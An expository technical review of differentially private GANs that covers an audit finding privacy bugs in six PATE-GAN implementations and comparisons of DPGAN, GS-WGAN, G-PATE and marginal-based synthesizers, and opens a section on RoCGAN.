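The original paper reported that PATE-GAN outperformed DPGAN on every dataset. The six implementations beat DPGAN's published scores in 13 of 24 comparisons, but in none of those on the credit card data.

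### The true label counts

With the 2019 release, the user supplies the number of real records with each label, and the model generates exactly that many of each. Ganev and colleagues left this out of their main tests because it leaks information. When they put it back, the score on the credit card data rose from 0.5000 to 0.8760, and the average drop shrank from 24.57% to 3.34%.

The closest match to the published results therefore comes from a GAN that uses unprotected label counts and a single discriminator trained on all the real records. This doesn't prove that the original team produced its scores this way.

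The leak lets an attacker who knows every transaction but one work out whether the missing one is a fraud. If 491 of the known transactions are frauds and the synthetic dataset has 492, the missing transaction is a fraud. No finite ε allows this, because a count of 492 is certain if that transaction is a fraud and impossible if it isn't.

Protecting the counts would add little error for a large dataset. Using ε = 0.1 of the privacy budget on them adds Laplace noise with a typical size of 10, or about 2% of the 492 frauds. The cervical cancer data have only 55 positive biopsies, so the same noise would be an error of about 18%.

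### How the audit works

Two groups had already found privacy problems in PATE-GAN implementations. Ganev and colleagues report that in 2022 Stadler and colleagues tested the 2019 release with a target record designed to be as exposed as possible, and found that it leaked more than it should. In 2023 van Breugel and colleagues found that synthcity's version was less private than CTGAN and ADS-GAN, which have no DP guarantee. Neither group investigated the causes.

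A DP audit uses the definition of differential privacy in reverse. At ε = 1, nobody who sees the output should be able to tell whether a record was in the data more than about 73% of the time. An attacker who does clearly better than that has shown that the true ε is higher. Ganev and colleagues set this up as a guessing game:

1. Take a dataset that contains the target record, and a copy without it.
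2. Train the model from scratch 1,000 times on each, and generate a synthetic dataset every time.
3. Reduce each synthetic dataset to a short list of numbers. Train a random forest on the first 400 runs to tell the two cases apart, and use the next 200 to choose its cut-off.
4. Let it guess on the last 400 runs. Count how often it claims that the record was there when it was not (the rate α) and how often it misses the record (the rate β).
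5. Replace both rates with the upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals, written with a bar, and compute

$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\bar\alpha-\delta}{\bar\beta},\ \log\frac{1-\bar\beta-\delta}{\bar\alpha},\ 0\right\}$$

The second ratio comes from solving the DP limit on correct accusations, $1-\beta \le e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta$, for ε. The first comes from the corresponding limit on correct acquittals. Because the upper ends of the intervals overstate the attacker's error rates, the result is a lower bound on the true ε, apart from the small chance that an interval misses the true rate. If the attacker were wrong 10% of the time in both directions, the upper ends would be about 13.4% and the audit would give ε ≥ 1.87.

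The number of runs limits the largest ε the audit can report. An attacker who makes no mistakes in 400 guesses could still have a true error rate of up to 0.92%, so the largest possible result is log(0.991/0.0092), or about 4.7. An implementation with a true ε of 5 can therefore produce the same audit result as one with no privacy protection.

Ganev and colleagues used two attacks that rely only on the synthetic data. All the models were trained with ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.001.

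Stadler and colleagues' GroundHog attack summarizes each column of a synthetic dataset by its minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. Ganev and colleagues ran it on the cervical cancer data with five teachers. They tried a small version of the attack on each of the 64 patients who differed most from the rest, and chose the most exposed patient as the target.

The other attack, Querybased, counts how often each possible record appears in the output. It was tested with two teachers on an artificial dataset of four copies of the record (0, 0, 0), with (1, 1, 1) as the target. This worst case is legitimate because a DP guarantee has to hold for every dataset.

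Every implementation leaked far more than ε = 1 allows, under both attacks. The GroundHog result is more worrying because the target was a real patient and the attacker needed only published data. Earlier audits of other DP generators needed worst-case records and access to the model's internals for estimates tight enough to catch errors. When Ganev and colleagues repeated the calculation with another kind of confidence interval, the estimates were slightly higher in nine of the twelve cases.

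### Nineteen violations in the code

Ganev and colleagues also read the code, because an audit shows that a program leaks private information but not which part causes the leak. They found 19 privacy violations and five other bugs.

| Violation | Where | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teachers, no student and no record of the budget spent | 2019 release, Turing | One discriminator trains on all the records | Rewrite the program |
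| Teachers share data | 2019 release, 2021 release, synthcity, Turing | One record can change several votes | Give each record to one teacher for the whole run |
| Wrong noise on the votes | 2019 release, 2021 release, Turing | Too little noise, or the wrong kind | Correct the formula |
| Error in the δ term | 2019 release, Turing | Too little noise | Correct the operator |
| Faulty accountant | synthcity, Borealis, SmartNoise | Reported ε too low in synthcity, too high in the other two | Correct an index; restore a logarithm |
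| Data ranges read without protection | 2019 release, 2021 release, synthcity, Borealis | Extreme values show in the output | Use public ranges, or spend budget on private ones |
| True label counts | 2019 release | The exact counts show in the output | Add noise to the counts |

The 2019 release and the Turing version don't implement PATE. Each trains a single discriminator on all the data for a fixed number of steps, 10,000 and 100 respectively, regardless of how much privacy is lost. Both add Gaussian noise, but not enough. One reason in the 2019 release is a typing mistake. The code uses 10^5 to mean 100,000, but in Python that expression equals 15 because ^ is the bitwise XOR operator. If that number stands for 1/δ in the standard formula for Gaussian noise, the mistake halves the noise at ε = 1.

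In the 2021 release, an indexing error gives every teacher the last teacher's part of the data. Most records never reach the model, but a record in the last part can influence every vote. In synthcity, the teachers draw new records at each step, so each eventually trains on the whole dataset. Both errors break the argument that one person can change only one vote. If one record could change all the votes of ten teachers, the bound on each label's moments would be 100 times as large. A run that the accountant stops at ε = 1 would then have a proven guarantee of only about ε = 12.

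The 2021 release also adds noise of scale λ, but its privacy accounting is based on noise of scale 1/λ. At the default setting, λ = 1, the two are equal and the mistake has no effect. But λ = 1 uses up the privacy budget within a few steps, so Ganev and colleagues set λ to 0.001. The program then added noise of about a thousandth of a vote, while the accounting was based on noise of a thousand votes. Lowering λ to train for longer therefore removes the privacy protection.

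Two of the 19 violations make the reported ε too high. Borealis and SmartNoise leave out a logarithm, and after 1,000 steps their accountants showed about six times the value of the 2021 release. The error doesn't expose anyone, but correcting it would allow more training at the same ε.

Data ranges are the leak a programmer is most likely to overlook. Most of the implementations rescale each column by its real minimum and maximum, then reverse the rescaling at the end. If the oldest patient is 104 and the next oldest is 91, the range of ages in the synthetic data can show whether the oldest was included. The GroundHog attack uses these minimums and maximums. synthcity goes further and fits a mixture of bell curves to every real column, also without privacy protection. This makes the output columns realistic without any help from the votes, and may explain some of synthcity's scores.

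The other five bugs affect quality. For example, the 2021 release and synthcity use logistic regression models as teachers instead of neural networks, and refit the teachers from scratch at every step.

None of this explains why Borealis and SmartNoise leaked. Both keep the teachers' data apart and add the right amount of noise, and their accountants should stop training too early. Ganev and colleagues suggest that flaws in PATE-GAN's own analysis may be responsible, but the arithmetic makes this unlikely. In the Querybased test, two teachers voted under noise of about 1,000 votes. If the target record reversed both votes on all of the roughly 10,400 labels that ε = 1 allows, the number of "real" labels would change by about 10. Chance alone moves it by about 51, so even an attacker who saw every label would do little better than guess.

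The leak must have reached the output another way, and the data ranges are the obvious candidate. Borealis expects rescaled data, so Ganev and colleagues added rescaling based on the minimum and maximum. A (1, 1, 1) record among zeros would then change the maximum and be immediately detectable. SmartNoise can estimate ranges privately, but they switched this off in the usefulness tests and treated the ranges as public. If they did the same in the audit and took the ranges from each dataset, the same explanation would apply to SmartNoise.

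### Errors in the paper's own analysis

A programmer who followed the original PATE-GAN paper exactly would still have made mistakes. Ganev and colleagues list five differences between the paper's analysis and that of PATE, the method it builds on.

The PATE-GAN paper's text uses λ for the scale of the noise, but its privacy accounting formulas use λ for the inverse of that scale. The 2021 release and synthcity implement λ differently, though members of the same team wrote both. Adding noise of scale 1/λ throughout fixes the inconsistency.

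The PATE-GAN paper states that noise of scale λ makes each label (1/λ, 0)-DP. The correct figure is 2/λ, because a switched vote changes two counts. The accounting formula includes the 2, so the error affects readers who calculate the privacy loss from the text. Fan's 2020 paper, *A Survey of Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Networks*, repeated both the notation and the missing factor.

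PATE-GAN's accountant takes the smaller of two bounds for each label, while PATE's own code takes the smallest of three. The omitted bound is the noise parameter multiplied by the moment order l. Leaving it out can only make the reported loss too high. At λ = 0.001, it makes no difference for l up to 100, the highest moment that synthcity, Borealis and SmartNoise track.

The bound that rewards agreement between the teachers holds only when q, the chance that the noise overturns the majority, is below a limit that simplifies to $1/(e^{2\lambda}+1)$. PATE-GAN's algorithm omits this condition. The omission is harmless at λ = 0.001, because the accountant never uses the bound there, but at λ = 1 it can understate the privacy loss. For example, if the teachers split three to two, q is 0.28, well above the limit of 0.12, and the formula gives 0.43 for the first moment. The true value is 0.70 if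 one teacher changes sides.

PATE-GAN's final ε depends on the teachers' votes. Papernot and colleagues add noise to protect such an ε, but PATE-GAN outputs it without noise.

A programmer could fix all five without changing the design. The simplest fix for the missing condition and the unprotected ε is to use only the general bound, which doesn't depend on the votes. This loses no labels at λ = 0.001, but at settings such as λ = 0.02 it gives up the extra labels that agreement between the teachers would have allowed.

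Ganev and colleagues tested the programs as released and did not correct them. No one appears to have published scores for a version with every error corrected. That version would lose the label counts and the information about each column that was not counted against the privacy budget. It would have only the votes, which carry very little information at ε = 1.

### Images

The original team tested PATE-GAN only on tabular data. Mukherjee and colleagues tried it on images and got nothing recognisable, but their own implementation could have been the cause. They gave the teachers and the student the same network as their ordinary GAN's discriminator, and took the number of teachers, five, from the settings of the 2019 release.

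The reproduction makes a fault in their program a less likely explanation. Ganev and colleagues ran all six implementations on the MNIST digits and trained two types of classifier on the output. The 2019 release and the Turing version, the two in which a discriminator receives the real images, did much better than the other four. Among the four with teachers, synthcity improved slightly as ε rose, while the rest got worse between ε = 1 and ε = 10. No implementation gave promising results. The teachers and the noisy vote, which provide the privacy guarantee, seem to stop PATE-GAN from learning images.

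Mukherjee and colleagues also cite Fan's survey as saying that PATE-GAN is unsuitable for images, but Fan describes it as a method for tables and reports no test on images. Bie (2023) found in *Private GANs, Revisited* that GANs trained with DP-SGD outperformed GANs made private in any other way on standard image benchmarks.

### Whether anyone has fixed the bugs

In June 2024 Ganev and colleagues wrote to the developers of the 2019 release and the Turing version, and opened 11 reports on the public pages of the other four implementations, identifying the faulty lines of code and suggesting possible fixes. By February 2025 nobody had fixed any of the bugs.

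There is no published evidence that the errors have since been fixed. In June 2026, synthcity's documentation still offered PATE-GAN under the heading "Generating Synthetic Data with Differential Privacy Guarantees", without a warning. The documentation lists the settings but not the code, so it doesn't show whether the errors remain.

A newer audit of DP software also leaves the question open. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source libraries, including synthcity and SmartNoise, but not their PATE-GAN code. Its tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every noisy step, then runs it on a dataset that differs by one record and forces the noisy steps to give the same outputs. Anything that still changes, apart from the private inputs to those steps, has bypassed the noise. The tool also checks whether those inputs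 differ by more than the program assumes. Unlike a black-box audit, it can identify the noisy step where a violation occurs, but a programmer still has to find the cause, such as a missing clipping step.

Cebere and colleagues found 13 violations, several closely resembling those in PATE-GAN. In synthcity's version of PrivBayes, a generator that is not a GAN, the noise can shrink to zero at certain settings. The dpmm library read each column's range directly from the private data. SmartNoise's database query tool left out a logarithm in its accounting and, as in PATE-GAN, overstated the privacy loss. The researchers stopped at the first bug in each program, so there may be more. One error, in the widely used DP-SGD library Opacus, resembles one a user had reported more than two years earlier.

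Even with correct code, synthcity's PATE-GAN would not be useful at its documented defaults. With ten teachers and λ = 0.001, the noise overturns a unanimous vote 49.75% of the time.

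## Other places to add the noise: DPGAN, GS-WGAN and G-PATE

PATE-GAN adds its noise to the teachers' votes, which carry too little information to teach a generator much, especially about images. Designers who want a differential privacy (DP) guarantee can put the noise elsewhere, because information from the real records passes through several steps on its way to the generator:

1. The discriminator reads real records and computes a gradient for its own parameters.
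2. This gradient updates the discriminator.
3. The updated discriminator scores a generated sample and computes another gradient, which shows how to change the sample so that it scores better.
4. The generator uses that gradient to update its parameters.

By the post-processing rule, adding noise at one step protects everything computed from the noisy result, but nothing before that step. Where the noise is added therefore determines what the owner can publish.

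| Design | What receives the noise | What the owner may release | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN, dp-GAN, DP-CGAN | The gradient that updates the discriminator | Generator, discriminator, synthetic data | Real records and noise-free gradients |
| GS-WGAN | The gradient passed to the generator | Generator, synthetic data | All the discriminators |
| G-PATE | The teachers' votes on that gradient | Generator, synthetic data | All the teachers |
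| PATE-GAN | The teachers' votes on real or generated | Generator, student, synthetic data | All the teachers |

### Noise in the discriminator's updates

*Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2018) introduces DPGAN. The model is a Wasserstein GAN, so its discriminator gives raw scores instead of probabilities. DPGAN adds noise to the gradient in each discriminator update and trains the generator as usual. It keeps every discriminator weight within a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, instead of clipping each record's gradient as DP-SGD does. Xie and colleagues prove that this limits the length of every gradient if the inputs and the network's activations are also bounded. That limit sets the scale of the noise.

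The privacy accounting is the weak point. Xie and colleagues set the noise level by the formula

$$\sigma_n = \frac{2q\sqrt{n_d \log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where q is the share of the records in each batch and $n_d$ is the number of discriminator updates between two generator updates. Their proof covers one such group of updates, but they then apply the same ε to the finished generator. The MNIST run had 500,000 groups of five updates. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives a noise level of 0.016 for one group and about 11.4 for the whole run, some 700 times as much. The lower value is also outside the range in which the underlying theorem holds, since that theorem requires a noise level of at least 1. The ε values reported for DPGAN's digits, between 0.72 and 11.5, therefore don't describe the protection of the finished model.

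Torkzadehmahani, Kairouz and Paten (2020), in *DP-CGAN*, had already said that DPGAN's overall privacy accounting was unclear. Later work mostly uses ordinary DP-SGD with standard accounting, and "DPGAN" has become a general name for GANs that train their discriminator this way.

Zhang, Ji and Wang (2018), in *Differentially Private Releasing via Deep Generative Model (Technical Report)*, give two reasons for adding noise only to the discriminator's gradients. Only the discriminator has access to real records, and it usually has a simpler structure and fewer parameters than the generator, which makes the privacy loss easier to bound tightly. Their design, dp-GAN, adds three refinements to DP-SGD. It groups parameters by how large their gradients tend to be and clips each group's gradients separately. It also uses a small public dataset to set the clipping limits and to train the model before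 using the private records, which saves privacy budget for later training.

On MNIST at ε = 4, dp-GAN's digits had an inception score of 8.64, compared with 9.05 for an ordinary GAN and 9.96 for the real digits. This score rewards images that are both recognisable and varied. But Zhang and colleagues got their "public" data by setting aside 2% of the same image collection. A hospital is unlikely to have public records that match its private ones so closely.

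The proof that separate clipping causes no extra privacy loss also has a gap. It relies on parallel composition, the rule that privacy losses don't add up when each computation uses different people's records. But here one record affects the gradient of every group. With five groups, its total influence relative to the noise can be √5, or about 2.2, times as large as with one. The algorithm passes the number of groups to its privacy accountant, so the reported ε may still be right.

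DP-CGAN gives both networks the class label as an extra input, so the generator produces labelled images that can train a classifier directly. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues also clip the discriminator's gradients on real and generated images separately, then add the two and apply the noise. Clipping them together can let a large gradient from a generated image leave little of the information from the real one. At an ε below 10, classifiers trained on DP-CGAN's digits had an AUROC of 87.57%, against 92.17% for classifiers trained on real digits.

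### Noise only on what reaches the generator

An owner who plans to publish only the generator doesn't need a private discriminator. Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *GS-WGAN*, therefore train the discriminator on real data without noise and add the noise where its gradient passes to the generator. The chain rule splits the generator's gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_{\theta_G} L = \underbrace{\nabla_{G(z)} L}_{\text{from the discriminator}} \cdot \underbrace{J_{\theta_G} G(z)}_{\text{from the generator alone}}$$

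The generator's gradient is the product of two factors. The factor from the discriminator shows how each pixel of the sample should change. The other shows how each generator parameter affects each pixel, and it doesn't depend on real data. GS-WGAN clips the discriminator's factor and adds noise to it, but leaves the other unchanged.

Clipping gradients normally discards a lot of information. In a GAN with the standard loss, Chen and colleagues measured gradient lengths of about 12, varying by about 10, while a typical clipping limit is 4 or less. GS-WGAN uses a Wasserstein loss with a penalty that pushes the gradient's length towards 1. Clipping at 1 then removes little, and the limit doesn't need to be tuned.

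The disadvantage is that a discriminator trained without noise may depend heavily on a single record. Changing that record could reverse the gradient, so the noise has to hide the whole gradient and not just one record's share of it. At the noise level that Chen and colleagues chose, 1.07, their bound on the privacy loss from the gradient for a single generated image is ε ≈ 10.7, which is more than their entire budget of 10.

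To limit the privacy loss, GS-WGAN splits the data into 1,000 parts, gives each part its own discriminator, and picks one discriminator at random for every generator update. A record can then influence only about one update in a thousand. On MNIST, each discriminator has 60 images and is chosen about 20 times over 20,000 updates. Each discriminator first trains for 2,000 steps with a throwaway generator. This uses no privacy budget because the data owner releases neither network.

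At ε = 10 on MNIST, GS-WGAN had an inception score of 9.23, against 4.76 for a GAN trained with DP-SGD. The best classifiers trained on GS-WGAN's digits were 80% accurate, against 63% for the DP-SGD GAN's digits. GS-WGAN performs poorly at small privacy budgets. When Long and colleagues ran it at ε = 1, it did not converge, and classifiers trained on its digits were 14% accurate, against 10% for guessing.

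The same design suits data spread across many people's devices. Each device keeps its own discriminator and sends out only noisy gradients, so even the central server never receives unprotected information. Chen and colleagues tried this on handwriting from several hundred writers. Each update took about 150 kilobytes of traffic per device, compared with 39 megabytes for an earlier method, but with ε at 599 there was practically no privacy guarantee.

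### Why a gradient needs more noise than a vote

DP noise has to hide the largest change that one record can make. In a yes-or-no vote, a record can move two counts by one each, so two random numbers are enough. In a gradient, a record could change any of the numbers, so all of them need noise. If the change has a maximum length of C, each number receives noise of typical size σC. The noise across d numbers has a length of about σC√d, which grows with d, while the maximum length of the useful signal stays the same.

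With σ and C both set to 1, the noise has a length of about 1.4 on two vote counts and 28 on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. It has a length of about 1,300 on the 1.72 million parameters of the discriminator that Bie and two co-authors used on MNIST. At its own noise level, GS-WGAN adds noise of length 30 to a gradient of length 1. The generator can still learn because the noise points in a different random direction each time and partly averages out, but every extra update uses more of the privacy budget.

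This comparison leaves out batch size, so it makes adding noise to the discriminator's updates look worse than it is. DP-SGD sums the gradients of many records but needs only enough noise to hide one of them. In Bie's basic set-up, a batch has 128 real and 128 generated images, so the summed gradient can have a length of up to 256, compared with about 1,300 for the noise. With batches of 2,048 and σ = 4, the sum can reach 4,096, compared with about 5,200 for the noise. GS-WGAN doesn't benefit from larger batches in this way, because each generated image needs its own noise and the privacy loss of an update grows in proportion to the batch size.

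### G-PATE: a vote on the direction of change

G-PATE keeps PATE-GAN's teachers but removes the student discriminator, which learns only from generated samples. Chen and colleagues had found a problem with this student when they tried PATE-GAN on images. After a few iterations, all the teachers classified every generated sample as fake, and the gradients for the student and the generator vanished. Different starting weights, different network sizes and extra updates delayed the failure, but training always got stuck within 1,000 iterations.

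In G-PATE, the teachers tell the generator how to change each sample, and they do it by voting:

1. The generator makes a sample. Each teacher trains on its own part of the real data, then computes how the sample should change to look more real to that teacher. For an MNIST digit, the result is a list of 784 numbers.
2. A random matrix compresses every teacher's list to ten numbers. The matrix doesn't depend on the data, so this step uses no privacy budget.
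3. The program limits each of the ten numbers to a fixed range and divides that range into bins. Each teacher votes for the bin that holds its number.
4. For each of the ten numbers, the program adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts and takes the middle of the winning bin. If the noisy top count is too low, it returns nothing.
5. The same matrix expands the ten results to 784 numbers. The generator then learns to produce the sample with those changes added.

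The compression cuts the number of votes per image from 784 to ten. It works because neighbouring pixels usually change together, which means far fewer than 784 numbers can describe most of the useful change. Long and colleagues tested its effect on MNIST at ε = 1. Classifiers trained on the synthetic digits were 58.8% accurate with ten numbers, 46.4% with five and 56.0% with twenty. Without compression they were 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing.

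Accuracy also rose with the number of teachers, from 42.4% with 2,000 to 52.2% with 3,000 and 58.8% with 4,000. With 4,000 teachers, each has only 15 MNIST images. On average, 60.4% of the teachers voted for the most popular bin and 39.1% for the runner-up, so each of the ten votes is in effect close to a choice between raising and lowering a number. With the noise that Long and colleagues used at ε = 1, the most popular bin would win about 70% of the time. In PATE-GAN, with 285 teachers and λ = 0.001, the noise leaves the result of even a unanimous vote unchanged only 57% of the time.

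Long and colleagues tested whether the teachers were necessary by applying the same compression and binning to a GAN trained with DP-SGD. That GAN reached 20% accuracy at ε = 1 and 56% at ε = 10, while G-PATE reached 59% and 81%.

G-PATE's ε, like PATE-GAN's, depends on how the teachers voted, so publishing ε reveals a little about the data. Chen and colleagues left G-PATE out of part of their comparison for this reason. An accounting method that ignores the votes avoids the problem but lowers accuracy modestly, from 58.8% to 54.8% on MNIST at ε = 1.

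Long and colleagues also tested G-PATE on the credit card transactions from the PATE-GAN paper. They protected the number of frauds by using 0.01 of the privacy budget of ε = 1 for a noisy count, whereas the 2019 release of PATE-GAN used the exact count. The table gives averages over four types of classifier. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is harder to score well on than AUROC when one class is rare. Random guessing gets an AUPRC of about 0.002 here because only about 0.2% of the transactions are frauds.

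| Source of training data | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Real transactions | 0.965 | 0.705 |
| GAN without privacy | 0.942 | 0.417 |
| G-PATE | 0.907 | 0.439 |
| PATE-GAN | 0.887 | 0.405 |
| DP-GAN | 0.874 | 0.396 |

G-PATE leads the other two private methods by a small margin. But the comparison with PATE-GAN and DP-GAN is weak, because Long and colleagues took the AUROC figures for both from the PATE-GAN paper, and none of the six public implementations of PATE-GAN has come near that paper's score on these data. G-PATE also had a higher AUPRC than the GAN with no privacy, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths reflect the training set-up as much as the privacy method.

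### More steps for a weakened discriminator

Between 2019 and 2021, GS-WGAN, G-PATE and others reported large gains over GANs trained with DP-SGD. Bie's team argue that those GANs did badly because researchers had copied their training recipes from ordinary GANs. Noise makes the discriminator worse but doesn't change how the generator is trained, so the discriminator can't keep up. An ordinary discriminator told real digits from generated ones with about 60% accuracy. With noise and one discriminator step per generator step, accuracy fell to 50% at the start of training and never recovered, so the discriminator was only guessing and gave the generator no useful feedback.

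The remedy is to train the discriminator for more steps before each generator step. This doesn't increase ε, because only the discriminator's steps read real data. At ε = 10 on MNIST, the budget allowed 450,000 discriminator steps however the generator's steps were spaced. Going from one to 50 discriminator steps per generator step had a dramatic effect:

| Discriminator steps per generator step | Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) | Classifier accuracy |
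|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205.3 | 40.3% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 93.0% |

On Fashion-MNIST, 100 discriminator steps per generator update worked best. With more, the generator gets too few updates before the privacy budget runs out. Too few discriminator steps also waste budget. With ten per update, the best MNIST results came after 50,000 steps, at ε ≈ 2.85. Further training made the images worse, as the generator began to produce near-copies of the same few sixes and sevens, a failure called mode collapse.

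Bie's team tested their explanation in two ways. First, they trained a GAN without privacy, saved it partway and continued training with noise. With few discriminator steps per generator step, the images deteriorated. With 50, the discriminator's accuracy stayed close to that of a GAN without noise, and the images kept improving. Second, they kept one discriminator step and lowered the noise, which allows fewer steps in total. The best classifier accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 93% from extra discriminator steps. The extra steps compensate for the noise rather than improving GANs in general, since an ordinary GAN's classifier accuracy fell from 97.0% to 91.3% at ten discriminator steps.

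Larger batches also helped, as did a schedule that starts with one discriminator step and adds more when the discriminator performs poorly. Its performance is measured only on generated images, which uses no privacy budget. The table below gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on synthetic images from each method. Long and colleagues ran the first four methods. The last two rows come from Bie's team, who quote the diffusion model's figures from its designers.

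| Method | MNIST, ε = 1 | MNIST, ε = 10 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 1 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATE-GAN | 41.7% | 66.7% | 42.2% | 62.2% |
| GS-WGAN | 14.3% | 80.7% | 16.6% | 65.8% |
| G-PATE | 58.8% | 80.9% | 58.1% | 69.3% |
| DPGAN, older recipe | 40.4% | 80.1% | 10.5% | 61.0% |
| DPGAN, retuned by Bie's team | 81.3% | 95.1% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Diffusion model with DP-SGD | 95.3% | 97.3% | 79.4% | 84.9% |

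Without privacy, the same GAN reached 97.0% on MNIST and 79.5% on Fashion-MNIST, so at ε = 10 the retuned version recovers most of the accuracy lost to privacy. It beats every GAN that moves the noise elsewhere, at both budgets. The older figures depend heavily on who ran the experiment. In Chen and colleagues' tests at ε = 10, a GAN with DP-SGD reached 63% on MNIST rather than 80%, and an earlier version of G-PATE reached 51% rather than 81%. Long and colleagues used public PATE-GAN code, so the errors that Ganev and colleagues later found may have raised PATE-GAN's scores.

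The results are less impressive on faces. On small colour images from CelebA at ε = 10, a classifier trained on the retuned GAN's images identified gender correctly 82.4% of the time, more often than with any earlier private GAN. But the images were poor, with a Fréchet inception distance of 171 against 30 for the GAN without privacy. The stated ε also covers only one training run, and Bie's team chose some settings by comparing many runs on the same data. A hospital would have to count such a search on its patients' data against its privacy budget, or tune on public data instead.

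### Rare classes

Average accuracy can hide what happens to small groups, which often matter most in medical or fraud data. In *DP-SGD vs PATE*, a 2022 study that predates the audit of PATE-GAN, Ganev trained PATE-GAN and DP-WGAN on MNIST with deliberately uneven classes. DP-WGAN trains its discriminator with DP-SGD. In one test, the eights had a quarter or a tenth of their usual number of images, and the other nine digits had up to 5,000 each. Ganev trained five models for each setting, at ε = 0.5, 5 and 15 and without DP.

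The two methods distort class sizes in opposite directions. As privacy tightens, DP-WGAN evens them out, producing too many images of rare digits and too few of common ones, while PATE-GAN makes large classes larger and small ones smaller. With the eights cut to a tenth, PATE-GAN produced none, while DP-WGAN still produced some. PATE-GAN failed even without DP, and with either one teacher or 100, so the cause is its design rather than the noise. Ganev suggests that the teachers never accept a generated eight as real, which leaves the student nothing to learn from.

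PATE-GAN did better on most other measures. Its class sizes changed less, and classifiers trained on its images lost less accuracy on each digit. At ε = 0.5, classifiers trained on DP-WGAN's images did no better than guessing. PATE-GAN improved when Ganev added moderate noise (ε = 5 and 15), possibly because the noise acts like a regulariser.

A synthetic patient dataset from DP-WGAN could make a rare disease look common, and one from PATE-GAN could leave it out. If the purpose is to find rare cases, as in fraud detection, DP-SGD is safer, because a distorted class can be reweighted but a missing one can't be recovered. PATE-GAN's milder losses on the common digits are also uncertain, because errors like those in the public PATE-GAN code may have affected them.

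### Private GANs against other private generators

A separate group published the diffusion model in the table of image results at about the same time. Bie's team acknowledge that it outperforms their GANs, and the margin is widest at the small budget, with 95.3% against 81.3% on MNIST at ε = 1. On the CelebA faces, its Fréchet inception distance was 21, against 171 for the retuned GAN. These figures date from 2022 and 2023, and both groups used small images.

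More recent evidence on images supports the same conclusion. *SoK* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GANs, variational autoencoders, diffusion models and other methods on celebrity faces, skin photographs and chest X-rays. Diffusion-based methods generally gave the best balance of usefulness and privacy. However, the study measured privacy by membership inference attacks rather than ε, so the ranking applies to the model families more than to their DP versions.

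For tabular data, the strongest alternatives to GANs are methods that don't use neural networks, such as MST and AIM. They count how often combinations of values occur in a few columns at a time, for example each age group with each diagnosis. They add noise to these counts, called marginals, then fit a graphical model that describes which columns depend on which, and draw synthetic rows from it. One person changes only one cell in each table of counts, so the noise can be small, much as with a vote. A GAN trained with DP-SGD has to add noise across every parameter of a discriminator.

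Recent papers rank statistical methods above private GANs. *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) describes the performance of five private GANs, including DP-GAN and PATE-GAN, as limited. It also notes that three statistical methods, PrivBayes, MST and DPSyn, did best in the data synthesis contests that the US standards institute NIST held in 2018 and 2020. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a study of fairness in synthetic data, uses AIM and MST because recent benchmarks consistently put such methods ahead of private GANs. *CoRTeC* (2026), which proposes a rival method, cites a comparison that ranked marginal-based methods highest, with MST first.

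*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) names GEM, a generator that learns from noisy marginals instead of a discriminator, as the strongest neural method and treats AIM as the state of the art overall. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025), on behavioural health data, describes PATECTGAN, a GAN for tables that uses PATE, as resource-intensive to train and less efficient on small datasets, which many hospitals have.

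The ranking has two weaknesses. Marginal-based methods measure only a few columns at a time, so they can miss patterns across many columns that a GAN could in principle learn. *CoRTeC* points to evidence that standard benchmarks don't test for such patterns. Bie's team retuned their GANs only for images, and extra discriminator steps might also narrow the gap on tables. For an ordinary table with a few dozen columns and a small privacy budget, though, the published comparisons favour MST or AIM over any private GAN.

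## RoCGAN: a second generator pathway against noisy input, not a privacy defence

The "robust" in RoCGAN (robust conditional GAN) refers to robustness against noise in the input images. Chrysos, Kossaifi and Zafeiriou introduced the model in *Robust Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). They made no privacy claim for it and ran no membership inference attacks on it.

### Conditional GANs and noisy input

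A plain generator starts from random numbers, so the user can't choose what it makes. A conditional GAN gives the generator an extra input s, such as a class label or a damaged photograph, and the discriminator judges whether the output is realistic for that input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,y}[\log D(y\mid s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s,z}[\log(1-D(G(s,z)\mid s))]$$

Here y is the real output paired with s. When both are images, the task is called image-to-image translation, such as turning a map into a satellite photograph or restoring a damaged picture. The generator usually consists of an encoder, which compresses the input image into a short code, and a decoder, which expands the code into the output image.

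Training normally adds two more terms. The content loss is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the generator's output and the real target y. The feature-matching loss compares the discriminator's internal activations on the two images.

None of these terms controls what happens when the input differs from the training inputs. Extra noise in s changes the code that the encoder produces, and the decoder may never have trained on a code like that, so its output can be far from any plausible image. Chrysos and colleagues wanted to keep the output close to realistic images even when the input is badly corrupted.

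### The design

RoCGAN changes only the generator, which gets two pathways during training:

1. The regression pathway is the ordinary one. Its encoder e compresses the input s, and the decoder d produces the output, G(s) = d(e(s)).
2. The autoencoder pathway takes the real target image y instead. A second encoder e′ compresses y, and the decoder tries to rebuild the same image, d(e′(y)).
3. Both pathways use the same decoder weights, so the decoder that produces the model's output also learns to rebuild real target images.
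4. After training, the owner discards the second encoder. The finished generator is the same size as an ordinary one and costs no more to run.

The full loss adds two terms to that of the conditional GAN:

$$L = L_{\text{cGAN}} + \lambda_{ae}\sum_n \lVert d(e'(y_n)) - y_n\rVert_1 + \lambda_l \sum_n \lVert e(s_n) - e'(y_n)\rVert_1$$

The λ_ae term is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The λ_l term is the latent loss, which pushes the code of a corrupted image towards the code of its clean original. Chrysos and colleagues set λ_ae to 100 and λ_l to 25. For generators with shortcuts from the encoder straight to the decoder, they added a penalty on correlations within the code, because shortcuts make the main route harder to train.

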